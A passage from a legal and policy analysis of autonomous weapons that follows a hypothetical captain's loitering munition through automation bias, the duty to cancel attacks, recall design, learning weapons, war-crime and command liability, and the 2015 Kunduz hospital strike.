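The captain's position would then depend on whether the gap was visible. If staff report a clear road from a live picture, the captain has reasonable information, even if it turns out to be wrong. But a captain who hears "road clear" and does not ask when someone last looked has missed an obvious question. The Nuremberg judges similarly required generals to ask for more information when the reports they received were inadequate on their face. Voss tells commanders to press for answers before they decide, though sometimes nobody may know the answer.

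### Trusting the weapon too much or too little

Information helps only if the captain gives it the right weight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Both have led to deaths in air defence.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms.

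In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Some researchers attribute the mistake to the mental overload of officers who were also fighting gunboats, and think better automation might have prevented it.

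Work also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces to mistaken identification, mostly by people rather than machines. A captain who generally dislikes machines, and so refuses to use a well-tested munition within its certified operating conditions, may therefore put civilians in more danger.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either an AI or a human analyst, described either as highly competent or as still being tested. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence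 and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

The participants were members of the public, who faced no real aircraft and no enemy, and most people have used AI much more since then. Still, the pattern suggests that a captain who has had a short course on the munition may be in the group most likely to trust it too much, especially if the course dwelt on its successes. The effect of the description also matters, because "certified" is a reassuring word and a captain may feel reassured about conditions that the certificate does not cover.

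There is less evidence about serving officers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the American Army and Naval war colleges and reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that they could support the use of AI in war without trusting it. This may be healthy scepticism, or officers may be willing to use a weapon they doubt because their superiors expect them to. A survey of attitudes cannot show which, and it records what officers think in a classroom, not what they think when a target is about to escape.

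Armies can do something about the problem even without better studies. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS recommended that states take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias, and give users interfaces they can understand. The munition's console could show the light and traffic limits next to the latest count and the time of that count, with "not tested" where there are no data. Trainers could also let captains watch the munition fail in exercises, because a captain who has seen it dive at a tractor will probably ask what is on the road before launching it.

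## When conditions change after activation

A munition launched under approved conditions can be outside them a few minutes later. Suppose the captain launches it in daylight over open country, against ten enemy tanks that scouts have just seen. The area contains 30 civilian vehicles, and the limit is 40. In minute 12 of the 30-minute flight, before the munition has attacked anything, a convoy of 60 buses and cars full of evacuees turns onto the road that crosses the area. If the convoy drives at 30 kilometres an hour with 50 metres between vehicles, the last one will leave the area in about minute 27.

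### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as an ambulance does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Unlike the rule for planners in Article 57(2)(a), it does not name the people it binds. According to the ICRC's Commentary, it mainly binds those who carry out the attack. In a bombing raid that means the pilot, who may notice a school bus beside the target and turn away.

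Because nobody is on board an autonomous munition, the duty to respond falls on anyone who knows that conditions have changed and can act on it. A drone operator who sees an unexpected convoy and can recall the munition has this duty as much as the commander does.

The words "becomes apparent" imply that somebody notices, but it is hard to defend a literal reading that would benefit a captain who stopped looking after the launch. This is because Article 57(1) also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and the ICRC's study of customary law describes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. A captain who has a scout drone over the road and sends it home at launch has not done everything feasible.

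The law has never required an attacker to be able to recall every weapon. Article 57(2)(b) does not make artillery unlawful, even though a gunner cannot call back a shell. Older cruise missiles could fly for an hour or more with no way to stop them. These comparisons only partly help the captain, because a shell is usually in the air for a minute or two and the cruise missile flew to a building that somebody had already chosen and checked. The captain's munition may select its target half an hour after the last human decision.

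Armies often want autonomous weapons because they can work without contact with an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that jamming or a cyber-attack can disable a weapon that depends on a link to its operator, and they expected this to push the United States towards full autonomy. Other weapons use autonomy only as a back-up. Just Security describes the drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, which could adjust their flight and attack after losing the radio signal, although operators had selected the final target groups. Losing the link matters less in that case because a person has at least judged what the drone will attack.

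If the captain sees the convoy but cannot reach the munition, Article 57(2)(b) cannot require a recall. It can still require other measures, such as telephoning the local police to stop the convoy before it enters the area. The larger legal questions are then whether, at launch, a reasonably well-informed captain would have expected the convoy, and whether Article 57(2)(a)(ii) required a weapon that could be recalled.

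### When the attack begins and ends

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but does not specify when such an act starts. The starting point hardly matters with a rifle, because the decision and the shot are a moment apart, but with an autonomous weapon it affects whether the captain has an attack to cancel in minute 12.

On one view, the attack begins at activation and lasts until the munition has struck or can no longer strike. The ICRC's demand that the user judge every possible strike before activation fits this view well. The attack would then still be under way in minute 12, so the captain would have to stop it if the law's conditions are met and a recall is feasible.

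The opposing view treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the munition selects a target. This fits Sari's point that nobody can finish verifying a target before identifying it. On this view, there is no attack to cancel in minute 12, and Article 57(2)(b) applies only during the final dive, which lasts a few seconds.

The second view could protect civilians less or more than the first. If activation is only preparation, the captain might claim that the rules on attack did not yet apply to the launch. But if the captain must take fresh precautions for every engagement, somebody has to look at the road again before each strike, and a munition out of contact would be almost impossible to use lawfully. Supporters of the second view can avoid both results by treating the launch as the decision to make every attack that follows. The captain's duties before activation are then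 much the same under both views, which differ mainly in the captain's duties afterwards.

The debate over landmines suggests a third answer. According to the ICRC's Commentary, the general feeling was that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. By that reasoning, an attack affecting the evacuees begins when they drive into the munition's search area, so a captain who learns of their entry in minute 12 has an attack to cancel.

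The first view is the most convincing for the captain's munition. The launch is the last decision a person has to make, and one warhead searching for half an hour is easily seen as a single attack. The view fits less well with a weapon that waits beside a road for a month, because the attack would legally last the whole month, even though the road would be empty for most of it. The landmine approach suits such a weapon better, as long as the commander's duty of constant care applies while the weapon waits.

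For weapons that can strike repeatedly, the proportionality assessment also depends on whether the whole flight counts as one attack or each engagement counts separately. If the flight is one attack, a commander may argue that the tanks destroyed in minute 5 justify the risk to a bus in minute 20. If each engagement is a separate attack, only the target of the strike in minute 20 can justify that risk.

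### The captain's choice in minute 12

Suppose the link works, and the captain knows about the convoy and knows that the munition has flown for 12 minutes without attacking. If the munition searches the whole area once, evenly, in 30 minutes, it has covered 40% so far. If the ten tanks had been scattered at random and had not moved, there would be less than a 1% chance that it had attacked none of them by now. The tanks have probably left, or are standing together in the part it has not reached.

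The right decision depends on which of these is true. If the tanks have gone and the munition encounters all 60 vehicles in the convoy, it has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of attacking one of them. The attack would bring no military advantage, so the captain must stop it. If all ten tanks are still there and the munition encounters tanks and convoy vehicles in random order, the chance falls to about 5%. That risk may not be excessive if the tanks are about to shell a town, though a single bus may carry 50 people.

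Article 57(2)(b) allows the captain to suspend the attack instead of cancelling it, but suspension would achieve little here because a munition that circled elsewhere until the convoy had passed would have about three minutes of flight left. The captain's orders may also decide the question before the law on attacks has to be applied. If the limit of 40 civilian vehicles applies throughout the flight and not just at launch, the captain must break off when there are 90, even if all the tanks are still there.

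### Keeping a way to stop the weapon

Commanders can reduce the need for a recall by shortening the flight. Suppose convoys use the road at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that one arrives during the flight is about 2% for a five-minute flight, 10% for 30 minutes and a third for two hours.

A smaller area also helps because fewer roads cross it and a commander can watch it more easily. But tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour could leave a square a quarter of the size in just over two minutes, so a small area works best against dug-in tanks.

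A recall requires a link to the munition, but a slow one is enough. An order to stop is only a few characters, so a transmitter can repeat it on slow signals, which are harder to jam than the fast connection that video needs. Designers must also decide what the munition does when it receives no signal. It could continue unless somebody recalls it, or stop unless somebody renews its permission, say every five minutes. With the second design, the captain could withhold permission in minute 15, when about half the convoy had entered the area. But an enemy could also stop every munition by jamming the renewals.

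Under paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get input from its operator. The same rule applies to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If the weapon has lost its link to the operator, it can only end the engagement.

The phrase about other constraints is broad enough to cover light and traffic, so the paragraph could require the munition to stop when the convoy arrives. This works only if the munition can detect the change. A light sensor can easily register dusk, but the accuracy of a civilian vehicle count depends on how well the munition recognizes such vehicles and how much of the area it has covered. The captain must also have set a traffic limit, because otherwise there is no intention to compare with the traffic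 on the road.

The Directive does not define "engagement" either, so the dispute about attacks recurs here. If an engagement starts only when the munition selects a target, the paragraph has no effect in minute 12. The better reading includes the search, because an engagement lasting only seconds would hardly need limits on time and area.

The Directive also does not require a weapon to stop whenever it loses contact. Its glossary lists degraded communications and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, but states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. A Senate committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill appears stricter. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to allow human operators to supervise them, with ways to intervene or terminate and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Taken literally,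 that would rule out a munition that operators cannot contact for 30 minutes.

### Conditions set in advance

A commander can decide before activation what should happen if conditions change. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this with an "advance control directive", which would govern an autonomous system for a set period when people cannot intervene. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later cannot decide for themselves.

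Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, expects most of the work to happen before the operation. Commanders, lawyers, technical experts and simulation specialists would run through many scenarios, slowing down events that happen too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that unfold over days. The resulting document would describe the weapon's capabilities, the terrain and weather, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the legal obligations, and who is responsible for what. It would also require records for later review. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the document and carry out the response chosen for the closest match.

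One rule might require the captain's munition to leave the area if it detects ten or more vehicles other than tanks along any kilometre of road. The convoy would trigger that rule, since 20 of its vehicles fill a kilometre. A traffic jam might trigger it too, in which case the captain would lose a munition without harming anyone.

The commander's orders would also have to cover changes in the target. According to Just Security, if a tank formation scatters before a swarm reaches it, hunting the tanks individually arguably breaks the link with the human judgment that chose the formation. A commander could avoid this before launch by ordering the swarm to return if it does not find the tanks in formation.

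The medical comparison is weaker in two respects. Unlike a patient, who accepts risks to their own body, the captain accepts risks for evacuees who have not agreed to them. A doctor can also interpret a patient's wishes in situations the document did not foresee, but nobody is beside the munition to interpret the captain's. Devitt partly allows for this by expecting such directives to contain many more options than orders to soldiers, who can work out how to carry out the commander's aim.

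Devitt also expects the limits to vary with each commander's appetite for risk. That is acceptable only within the certified envelope. A cautious captain may lower the traffic limit to 20, but no captain may raise it to 90 by signing a document. Devitt does not set specific legal requirements for such a directive. Legally, it would mainly be useful for carrying out, in advance, the duty to cancel. It cannot replace a recall when the link works and the captain learns something that the planners missed.

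### Weapons that learn in use

The munition's software stays the same between updates, but some weapons may keep adjusting theirs after the army has fielded them. Their envelope can lapse even when the light, terrain and traffic all match the manual, because the tests covered an earlier version of the software.

The captain's munition destroys itself, so suppose the unit instead has a reusable armed drone with the same approved conditions and error rates. After each flight, its software adds the vehicles it destroyed to its examples of tanks. If it destroys a tracked excavator by mistake and nobody corrects the record, it becomes more likely to attack the next one. Suppose the rate at which it mistakenly attacks civilian vehicles rises from 1% to 3%. With 40 civilian vehicles in the area and the tanks gone, the chance that it attacks at least one rises from about a third to about 70%. The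 unit would struggle to notice the change from its own experience. Over 100 civilian vehicles, it should expect three mistaken attacks at the new rate, but even at the old rate it would see three or more about 8% of the time.

Learning can also make a weapon safer, and not every learned change requires another legal review. A drone that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank is doing the same task more efficiently. But if it learns to hit more tanks by attacking closer to civilian cars, the risk that the reviewers assessed has changed, and the weapon needs another review.

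Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, so its reviews have to look ahead. Many lawyers favour repeating the review at intervals after fielding, but a monthly review of a drone that keeps learning in the field would find changes in its behaviour only after the drone had already carried out attacks.

Field reviews can meet the requirement only if each one covers the drone's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next. That means restricting what the drone can learn, or reviewing it often enough that it cannot change much between reviews. If engineers can guarantee that its error rate will not exceed 2% before the next review, the army should set the traffic limit for 2% from the first day. Keeping the danger to civilians the same would then mean a limit of 20 vehicles instead of 40. If nobody can guarantee a ceiling, later reviews cannot make up for its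 absence, and the army should switch off learning in the field.

Even with a ceiling, reviewers need access to weapons in a combat zone and experts who can examine them. Ten drones that learn separately become ten different weapons, each with its own error rate. Software that reports its own changes would help reviewers decide which drones to examine first, but someone would still have to test them.

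### Reporting a mismatch

The people who set a weapon's operating limits need to know when the weapon or its environment changes. Paragraph 4.1.d(2) of Directive 3000.09 requires the officials who approve fielding to verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Under Section 3, each new operating state needs its own tests. Changes to the way a weapon moves between states, such as from searching to attacking, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

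The services do the monitoring, but the captain or a drone operator will often be the first to notice a mismatch between actual and certified conditions. The Directive's list of duties for combatant commanders does not include reporting such a mismatch, and the Directive does not specifically assign anyone to suspend a weapon. Its AI principles require that people be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but do not state who must do so or when. The Pentagon could add both duties during the yearly review of the Directive that the White House has ordered.

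Armies can adapt the procedure they already use for faulty ammunition. A unit that has a dangerous malfunction stops firing shells from the same production lot and reports the malfunction, and a higher authority can suspend the lot everywhere. For an autonomous munition, the equivalent of a lot is a software version, possibly combined with an operating condition. If the munition performs badly at dusk, the army can suspend its use at dusk and keep using it by day.

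Malfunction reports alone would miss important information. A munition that attacks one civilian car in a hundred, the rate found in testing, is not malfunctioning, so the crew may think there is nothing to report. Testers need to know how many civilian vehicles it passed over and how many it attacked, in what light and with which software. Because the munition destroys itself when it attacks, it would have to send this record before it dives.

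Near misses also help engineers find faults. If the munition tracks a bus as a tank for several seconds and then finds a real tank, nobody on the bus dies, but the recording shows the same fault as a strike on the bus would. Near misses are likely to be more common than mistaken strikes, so engineers could spot a rising error rate sooner. The Senate committee's draft would require a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

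Testers would then have to recreate the conditions, measure the error rate and send the result back to the units, with a new limit or a fresh approval if the change is large enough. The captain cannot treat the report alone as permission to resume. Under the Senate draft, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would judge the tests. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which may reduce its capacity to judge them.

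## Criminal and disciplinary liability of the commander

Suppose the captain launches the munition at dusk to stop ten escaping tanks, with 70 civilian vehicles in the search area. Both the light and the traffic are outside the operating envelope, and the munition dives into a bus and kills 20 passengers. Whether the captain has committed a war crime depends mostly on what the captain knew and expected at launch. Even if the strike was not a war crime, a military court may be able to punish the captain.

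### The war crimes a prosecutor could charge

Two treaties define the most likely crimes. Additional Protocol I calls them grave breaches and requires its parties to prosecute people who commit them. The *Rome Statute* (1998) lists the crimes that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try.

| | Additional Protocol I, Article 85(3) | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians | Making civilians the object of attack | Intentionally directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects |
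| Causing excessive harm | Launching an indiscriminate attack in the knowledge that it will cause excessive harm to civilians | Intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians |
| Result | Death or serious injury | None required |
| State of mind | The attacker must act "wilfully" | "Intent and knowledge", unless the Statute provides otherwise |

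The Protocol requires that an attack cause harm, while the Rome Statute does not. If a captain launches a munition at a column of refugees and it crashes in an empty field, the captain has committed a crime under the Rome Statute but not a grave breach of the Protocol.

According to a 2022 SIPRI study of human responsibility for autonomous weapons, neither treaty has a specific crime for an attack that merely fails to distinguish tanks from cars. The prosecutor would have to show that the captain was attacking civilians or knew that the harm would be excessive. Judges sometimes infer an attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon, as in the Martić case. Neglecting feasible precautions is not a war crime either, though it may help to prove an intention to hit civilians. Article 57, the rule that a launch outside certified conditions is most likely to break, therefore has no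 international criminal penalty of its own.

### Recklessness and virtual certainty

A reckless attacker foresees a risk of hitting civilians and takes it without justification, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. Neither treaty makes negligence enough for these crimes, but they seem to differ on whether recklessness is enough.

The ICTY's statute did not define the state of mind for attacks on civilians, so the judges drew on the Protocol's word "wilfully". The ICRC's Commentary on the Protocol applies that word to a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". SIPRI records that the judges likewise held, in cases including Strugar and Karadžić, that the required state of mind includes recklessness but not negligence.

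Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that the tribunals' rulings make recklessness enough for war crimes in general. The ICTY's own formula also fits recklessness awkwardly, because it requires an attacker to will the act and its consequences, and a reckless attacker usually hopes the consequences will not happen.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute is harder to interpret broadly. Under it, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) reports that the ICC's appeals judges required virtual certainty about future events in the Lubanga case. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that the court kept to this strict reading in the Katanga case and refused to base liability on foreseeing and accepting a risk.

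A lower standard is still arguable, because Article 30 applies unless the Statute provides otherwise, and Article 8 uses the word "intentionally". If that word sets a separate standard, it might cover *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in civil-law countries in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts it. SIPRI notes that scholars disagree about this, although many conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness.

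Virtual certainty is a very high standard for a weapon that errs by chance. Even if tests had shown a 20% error rate at dusk, the munition would have had only about a 60% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle before a tank. If the captain also knew that the tanks had left, and the munition was going to fly over all 70 vehicles, the chance that it would spare every one would be less than one in a million. But a captain who launches knowing there are no tanks on the road is hardly taking a risk for a military purpose.

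### Five versions of the same launch

The table shows how the crime of attacking civilians would probably apply to the strike on the bus.

| The captain's state of mind | By the ICTY's standard | By the usual reading of the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the munition would hit civilians and wanted it to | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew nobody had tested it at dusk, and accepted the risk | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
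| Never read the limits | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Relied on wrong data without reason to doubt it | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Obeyed an order to launch | Depends on the captain's own knowledge; the order is no defence | Depends on the captain's own knowledge; the order is sometimes a defence |

**Wanting the harm.** Suppose the captain knows from earlier flights that the munition mistakes buses for tanks, sees that the tanks have left, and launches to hit the buses on the road. The captain has used a software fault to aim. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether the law can treat a strike that a machine selects as a human act, and the answer is uncertain when the strike results from a malfunction. That uncertainty matters little here because the captain carried out the attack by deciding to launch at that road.

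The case would be harder to prove because the captain could blame the software. SIPRI warns that an autonomous weapon may help its user hide what they intended or knew. The prosecutor would need the drone pictures that showed no tanks, or the captain's reports of earlier mistakes.

**Accepting the risk.** This captain has read that nobody has tested the munition at dusk, knows about the 70 vehicles and launches anyway because the tanks are getting away. Experts consulted by SIPRI argued that using a weapon outside the circumstances its legal review allowed can help prove the user's intent or knowledge. That is true of some limits, such as a manual's warning that the munition attacks one civilian vehicle in five after sunset, which would show that the captain knew of a serious danger. If the manual says only "not tested after sunset", it shows that the captain knew the danger was unknown.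 Neither entry proves that the captain knew the munition would hit a bus.

The envelope is therefore better evidence of recklessness than of intent, and it would help a prosecutor more in a court that followed the ICTY than at the ICC. Even under the ICTY's standard, the captain could argue that the munition was searching for tanks and that the bus was never the object of attack. The prosecutor's best answer is that someone who cannot tell whether a weapon will recognise a bus has attacked whatever is on the road. That answer is stronger when there are 70 vehicles in the area than when there are two.

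The crime of causing excessive harm is no easier to prove. A captain who thought the munition would probably find a tank did not know that the attack "will" cause excessive loss. The trial judges in Galić required somewhat less under the Protocol, namely knowledge of circumstances that made excessive civilian casualties an expected result. The captain's knowledge of the 70 vehicles would count towards that, but a court could not use the untested error rate to determine what casualties to expect.

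Some reckless launches may escape even the lower standards. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises a 2021 article by the legal scholar Marta Bo, which found that even *dolus eventualis* would be hard to establish in most cases involving people who work with such systems. Automation changes what users notice and think about. A captain whose console displays "ready" may never consciously consider that the munition could hit a bus. If the same screen also displayed "not tested at dusk", the captain's claim not to have considered the risk would be much less believable.

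A captain who never opened the manual was negligent, and SIPRI gives ignoring a weapon's manual as a possible example of negligence. Neither treaty makes this a war crime, even though the captain could have learned of the danger in two minutes. A captain who didn't open the manual because they suspected what it said is in a different position, because they were aware of a risk.

National law may go further. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat such conduct as a disciplinary or administrative matter. The United States is not a party to either treaty, but American military law covers murder and manslaughter, and a prosecutor could charge a commander whose culpable negligence causes a death with involuntary manslaughter. The defence would argue that the deaths resulted from a lawful attack, so the prosecutor would probably have to show first that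 the launch broke the rules on attacks.

Suppose brigade headquarters wrongly told the captain that new tests had cleared the munition for use at dusk and that a live drone feed showed 30 vehicles, and the captain had no reason to doubt either statement. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excludes liability when a mistake of fact means that the person lacked the required state of mind. SIPRI adds that users may normally assume that the people who tested a weapon and wrote its manual acted in good faith.

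If a staff officer falsified the count so that the munition would hit the bus, the staff officer could be guilty of committing the crime through the captain. If the staff officer was only careless, probably nobody committed a war crime.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller does not see gaps in criminal responsibility as a special problem with autonomous weapons. He points out that a soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle while honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime. If machines misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, there should be fewer deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. Bo (2025) sets out Heller's argument and replies to it in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

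Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly, because armies publish too little about how often their own people misidentify targets. Human and machine errors also contribute to each other, and calling the result a "mistake" can hide failures in the whole targeting process. Bo expects courts to rely more on whether users could foresee and understand the risk, and less on whether they intended the harm.

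Heller is right about current law, since the captain with wrong data would be innocent if the weapon were a rifle. But a soldier's mistake about a vehicle usually happens once, while every copy of the munition can repeat the same mistake, and someone in the army may be able to see the pattern. Lowering the standard of fault would not necessarily make that person liable. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which investigators kept blaming pilots after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. A court might blame the captain in the same way, although as of May 2025 Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting.

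A colonel's order to launch matters only if the captain would otherwise be guilty. Under the ICTY's statute, a superior's order could reduce the sentence but was not a defence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows a defence if the captain had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to hit a column of buses is manifestly unlawful, but an order to exceed the 40-vehicle traffic limit is not, since some launches above that limit are lawful.

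The colonel can be guilty of ordering a war crime, but only on the basis of what the colonel personally knows. If the colonel has a test report showing that the munition regularly attacks buses at dusk and orders the launch for that reason, the colonel may be guilty while the captain, who believes that the weapon works, may be innocent.

### Failing to stop the munition

The captain may also commit an offence by failing to act. If the convoy enters the search area in the twelfth minute of a flight, the launch was within the envelope, but the captain would be at fault for watching 60 vehicles arrive and not sending the recall signal.

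SIPRI describes the law on criminal liability for omissions as unsettled. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act despite a duty to do so. But the delegates who drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left one out. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that it seems possible to commit a crime by omission only if the crime is defined by a result, such as a death. The Protocol's crimes are defined this way, but the Rome Statute's are crimes of directing or launching an attack, and a captain who leaves a munition in the air is not obviously doing either.

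A captain who knows that the tanks have left, sees the buses and wants the munition to hit them seems as blameworthy as one who launches at the buses, so it would be strange if only the second were guilty. Bo expects prosecutors to rely increasingly on omissions, because autonomous weapons reduce people's role to supervision.

### Why command responsibility fits badly

Command responsibility seems to avoid the problem of intent. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent, report and punish breaches by their forces, and Article 86 holds superiors responsible for failures to act. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if the commander knew or "should have known" of the crimes and did not take the necessary and reasonable measures. "Should have known" is close to negligence, which is not enough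 to convict the person who launches the attack.

The doctrine applies as usual when both superior and subordinate are human. If the captain deliberately uses the munition against refugees and the colonel finds out and does nothing, the colonel may be liable. But if the captain merely failed to read the manual, the captain has committed no war crime, so there is no crime for which to hold the colonel responsible, even if the colonel kept the manuals locked in an office.

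Some lawyers would therefore treat the weapon itself as the subordinate. The main proponents, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, since the commander can direct it, restrict it to an area or a period, and withdraw it. They also think the commander can be liable for a crime committed without a guilty mind. They compare this to the case of a subordinate who has an excuse, such as a mental disorder, but whose act remains unlawful and whose superior may still be responsible for not preventing it.

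On this approach, the captain would be the munition's commander, and a court could ask whether the captain should have known that it might attack a bus. For Buchan and Tsagourias, failing to install an available update that made a weapon more accurate could be negligence. But they connect effective control with constant real-time monitoring and the ability to abort. A commander could do neither with a munition that has lost its radio link, so their proposal might not cover the cases in which it is most needed.

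Spadaro, a specialist in international law, rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers. Commanders also direct, restrict and withdraw artillery, but no one considers artillery a subordinate. Several factors that the ICC used to identify effective control in the Bemba case, such as the power to promote or discipline, make sense only between people. Command responsibility also includes duties to punish and report crimes, but a commander cannot threaten a munition with punishment or report it to a prosecutor. Finally, soldiers are excused only in exceptional cases, while a machine never has a guilty mind.

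These objections seem decisive against stretching the present doctrine, but less so against changing the law. Some scholars have proposed changing it by amending the Rome Statute, making a new treaty or revising military codes. Spadaro fears that such a change would amount to punishing anyone nominally in control for negligence, which conflicts with the principle of no punishment without fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly considers it unjust to convict commanders for behaviour they could neither predict nor punish.

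That worry is strong when the munition does something that no test could have revealed, but much weaker when the captain ignored a written limit. A state could make it an offence to endanger civilians by recklessly using an autonomous weapon outside its certified conditions. The offence would punish the captain's own conduct without treating a machine as a criminal. It would have to allow for cases like the one in which howitzers would kill more people, or it would punish captains for choosing the safer weapon.

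Even without a change in the law, command responsibility can guide what commanders do beforehand. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021), by a US Army lawyer, proposes using the doctrine to define human control. Designers should ensure that commanders can understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate unexpected behaviour. Miller quotes Michael Meier, a senior legal adviser to the Army, as saying that a commander must first consider what testing shows the weapon can do reliably. Under Miller's approach, a colonel who issues the munition without explaining its limits has already failed in a command duty, even if it never hits a bus.

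Spadaro argues that a first malfunction also puts commanders on notice. After the munition hits a bus in error, the colonel may have to suspend its use until engineers have corrected it. If the colonel does not, and a crew then commits a war crime with the faulty munition, the colonel may be liable for not preventing it. But the warning does not by itself make the next strike a war crime. A crew that knows the munition hit one bus in error still does not know that it will hit another, so the ICC's standard of virtual certainty may protect the crew. It may then protect the colonel too, whose liability depends on a crime by the crew.

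### Disciplinary offences

Military discipline avoids most of these problems because the offence is disobeying an order. An American prosecutor who charges the captain under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice need not prove any intention towards the people on the bus.

The offence of disobeying an order is complete at launch. A captain who knowingly breaks a brigade order not to launch after sunset has committed it even if the munition destroys a tank and hurts no civilian. The same is true of a captain who knowingly launches in high wind against orders and endangers only the crew. Military discipline can therefore enforce every certified operating limit, including those unrelated to the law of war, provided that someone has issued them as orders.

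A captain who never read the manual can also be charged with dereliction, since the charge does not require actual knowledge of the duty. American military law defines simple negligence as the absence of due care, judged against what a reasonably careful person would have done in similar circumstances. A captain who received the manual and a training course but did not learn the weapon's certified limits would have little defence. If the captain relied on wrong data, however, the defence would be good, and investigators would turn to whoever supplied the data.

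A deliberate breach is more serious than an oversight, but a commander's superiors have wide discretion over how to handle both. They can send the case to a court-martial, impose a lesser punishment without a trial, write a reprimand that may end a career, or order more training. This lets them treat a captain who exceeded a certified vehicle limit to save lives differently from one who did not bother to count the vehicles. It also lets them treat a serious failure lightly, even when they may have contributed to it.

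### The Kunduz hospital strike

A case involving a crewed aircraft shows how this can work in practice. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The crew was supporting American special forces and Afghan troops, and its intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. In a press release, CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, blamed human errors compounded by failures of procedure and equipment.

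The crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m., according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. MSF staff started alerting American officials at about 2:19, but the message had to pass through several levels of command, and the ground commander did not halt the attack until about 2:38. The investigation found at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, which CENTCOM did not independently verify.

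MSF had given the Americans the correct coordinates, and officials had entered them in the military's no-strike list, but the crew did not have ready access to the list during the attack. A similar failure would occur if an autonomous weapon's test limits were recorded in a database but never reached the commander.

The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved in the attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had committed a war crime. Sixteen service members, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary action. *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) describes their punishments.

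| Measure | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Suspension from command and removal from Afghanistan | 1 |
| Letter of reprimand | 7 |
| Counselling | 6 |
| Retraining | 2 |

None of them faced a court-martial, RFE/RL reported. CENTCOM said that the errors were unintentional and that equipment failures were a mitigating factor. It added that a reprimand can block promotion or lead to dismissal from the service.

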